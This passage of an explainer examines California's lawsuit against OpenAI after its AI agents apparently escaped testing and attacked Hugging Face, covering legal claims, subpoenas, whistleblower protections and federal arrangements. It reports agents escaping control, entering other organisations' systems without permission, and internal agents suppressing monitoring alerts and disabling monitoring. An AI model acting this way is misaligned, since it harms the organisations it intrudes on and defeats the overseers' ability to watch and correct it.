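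The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisance. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or the introduction. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and California courts allow a claim under it to rest on the violation of another statute. The state could in principle base such a claim on a violation of SB 53, but the accounts of the claims in CBS News and IBTimes UK do not mention SB 53.

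In the unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI had assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

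That last allegation is close to what a compliance review would examine. If the policies were part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, breaking them could also violate that law. But the complaint's introduction doesn't identify the policies, and a public framework need not include an internal rule about sandboxes. To prove the allegation, the state would need the text of the rule, the date it was in force, and the record of what staff did.

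The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, so OpenAI could be liable under it even if it had followed its framework exactly. A public nuisance is a condition that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as pollution from a factory. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI may argue that a few intrusions don't endanger the public, and the court would have to decide how far the old doctrine of public nuisance extends to software.

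The state probably had practical reasons to rely on these older laws. It had already said that the attack wasn't reportable under SB 53, and the wording of OpenAI's framework was in dispute after the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. To show deception, the state can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened, without settling what the framework required.

It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of the 80 reported losses of control counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. If the court counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a violation by both, the total for that incident would be $3.5 million. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a single violation, but the state would have to prove violations of that law.

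The suit's other remedies could matter more. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If a judge ordered these measures, an auditor would have a standard that OpenAI couldn't rewrite, and a court could enforce it.

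### What the subpoenas produced

The complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. The state says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms. OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). It also points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and the safeguards it has strengthened, and objects that the suit appears to single it out (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues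 OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

Both accounts could be largely accurate, since a company can hold several briefings and still hand over few original documents. Briefings help investigators understand what happened, but the company chooses what to include, and they are poor evidence of when somebody approved a test or ignored an alert. To establish that, the state needs the alert itself, the messages that followed and the job log.

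OpenAI may also not have had complete answers, since it was still reviewing its 50 petabytes of data in November. That would explain why it couldn't provide a final list of incidents after 48 days, but not why it would withhold a preliminary list, if it had one. The company had apparently counted more than 80 incidents by then.

If a company doesn't comply with an investigative subpoena in California, the state can ask a court to order compliance. A lawsuit gives the state more ways to get evidence through discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A judge settles disputes about what is relevant or privileged. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of Goyal's co-authors, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened".

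Discovery might fairly easily resolve how and when OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, it found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, its own investigators made the connection on 20 July. The two accounts may refer to different things, since OpenAI had already seen Hugging Face's public notice. The companies' messages from those days should show what each company knew and when.

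The public may not see much of this evidence. Judges often allow companies to keep trade secrets and security details confidential, and Myrow notes that a settlement before trial would limit what becomes public. A settlement could still include regular reports to the state or an independent monitor, so it would not necessarily end the scrutiny of OpenAI.

Much of the state's public case also comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited the company's admission in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Companies may disclose less if their admissions are quoted in lawsuits. This is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, so that a company that reports its failures doesn't end up worse off than one that hides them.

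### Employees as witnesses

An employee can tell an investigator which log to ask for, or that a log is missing. Under SB 53, a developer can't punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, or use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting it. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

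These protections cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify. An engineer who runs the computing cluster might not, although that engineer could be the only person who knows about an unlogged training run. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government, but breaking a voluntary pledge may not be illegal.

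The dismissals at OpenAI show that legal protection can depend on whom an employee tells. SB 53 may not protect Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is neither a government body nor an OpenAI manager. If he gave his warnings about monitoring to managers, the law is more likely to protect them. He would have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

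The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in some ways. It covers contractors and former workers as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of AI Act breaches. In California, the attorney general's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### The federal bill and the White House Accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal proposals would require audits of frontier AI companies. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its framework or to punish employees who report violations.

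The national arrangement is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and no authority can enforce it, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when signing its four assessment agreements in November.

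The Accord might still matter in court, because a company that falsely tells customers it follows the Accord could face the same kind of deception claim that California has brought against OpenAI. The claim would concern the false statement, so the company could avoid it by saying nothing about its compliance.

Federal investigators can act under existing law. Myrow reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide investigation, though such investigations can take years. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

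### Records that nobody kept or can read

A demand to preserve records only protects records that still exist. A subpoena cannot recover the transcripts that OpenAI lost when containers reset during the Hugging Face incident, although network logs at OpenAI or another company may show part of what the agents did. A judge can penalise a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep, but is unlikely to do so for a container that reset in July, before anyone had connected the agents with the attack.

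Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying which records developers must keep. Signatories of the EU's code of practice, for example, agree to keep each model's technical documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market. This documentation gives the Commission compute and energy figures for each declared model, but it does not include the job logs and chip inventory the Commission would need to find an undeclared one.

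Investigators may also receive more than they can use. If OpenAI gave California all 50 petabytes, the state would need engineers who understood the logs and enough computing power to search them. It would do better to ask first for an index of runs, then for every record from the few that matter. Someone on its staff would need to know that a checkpoint history exists, what a normal one looks like, and when a gap needs explaining.
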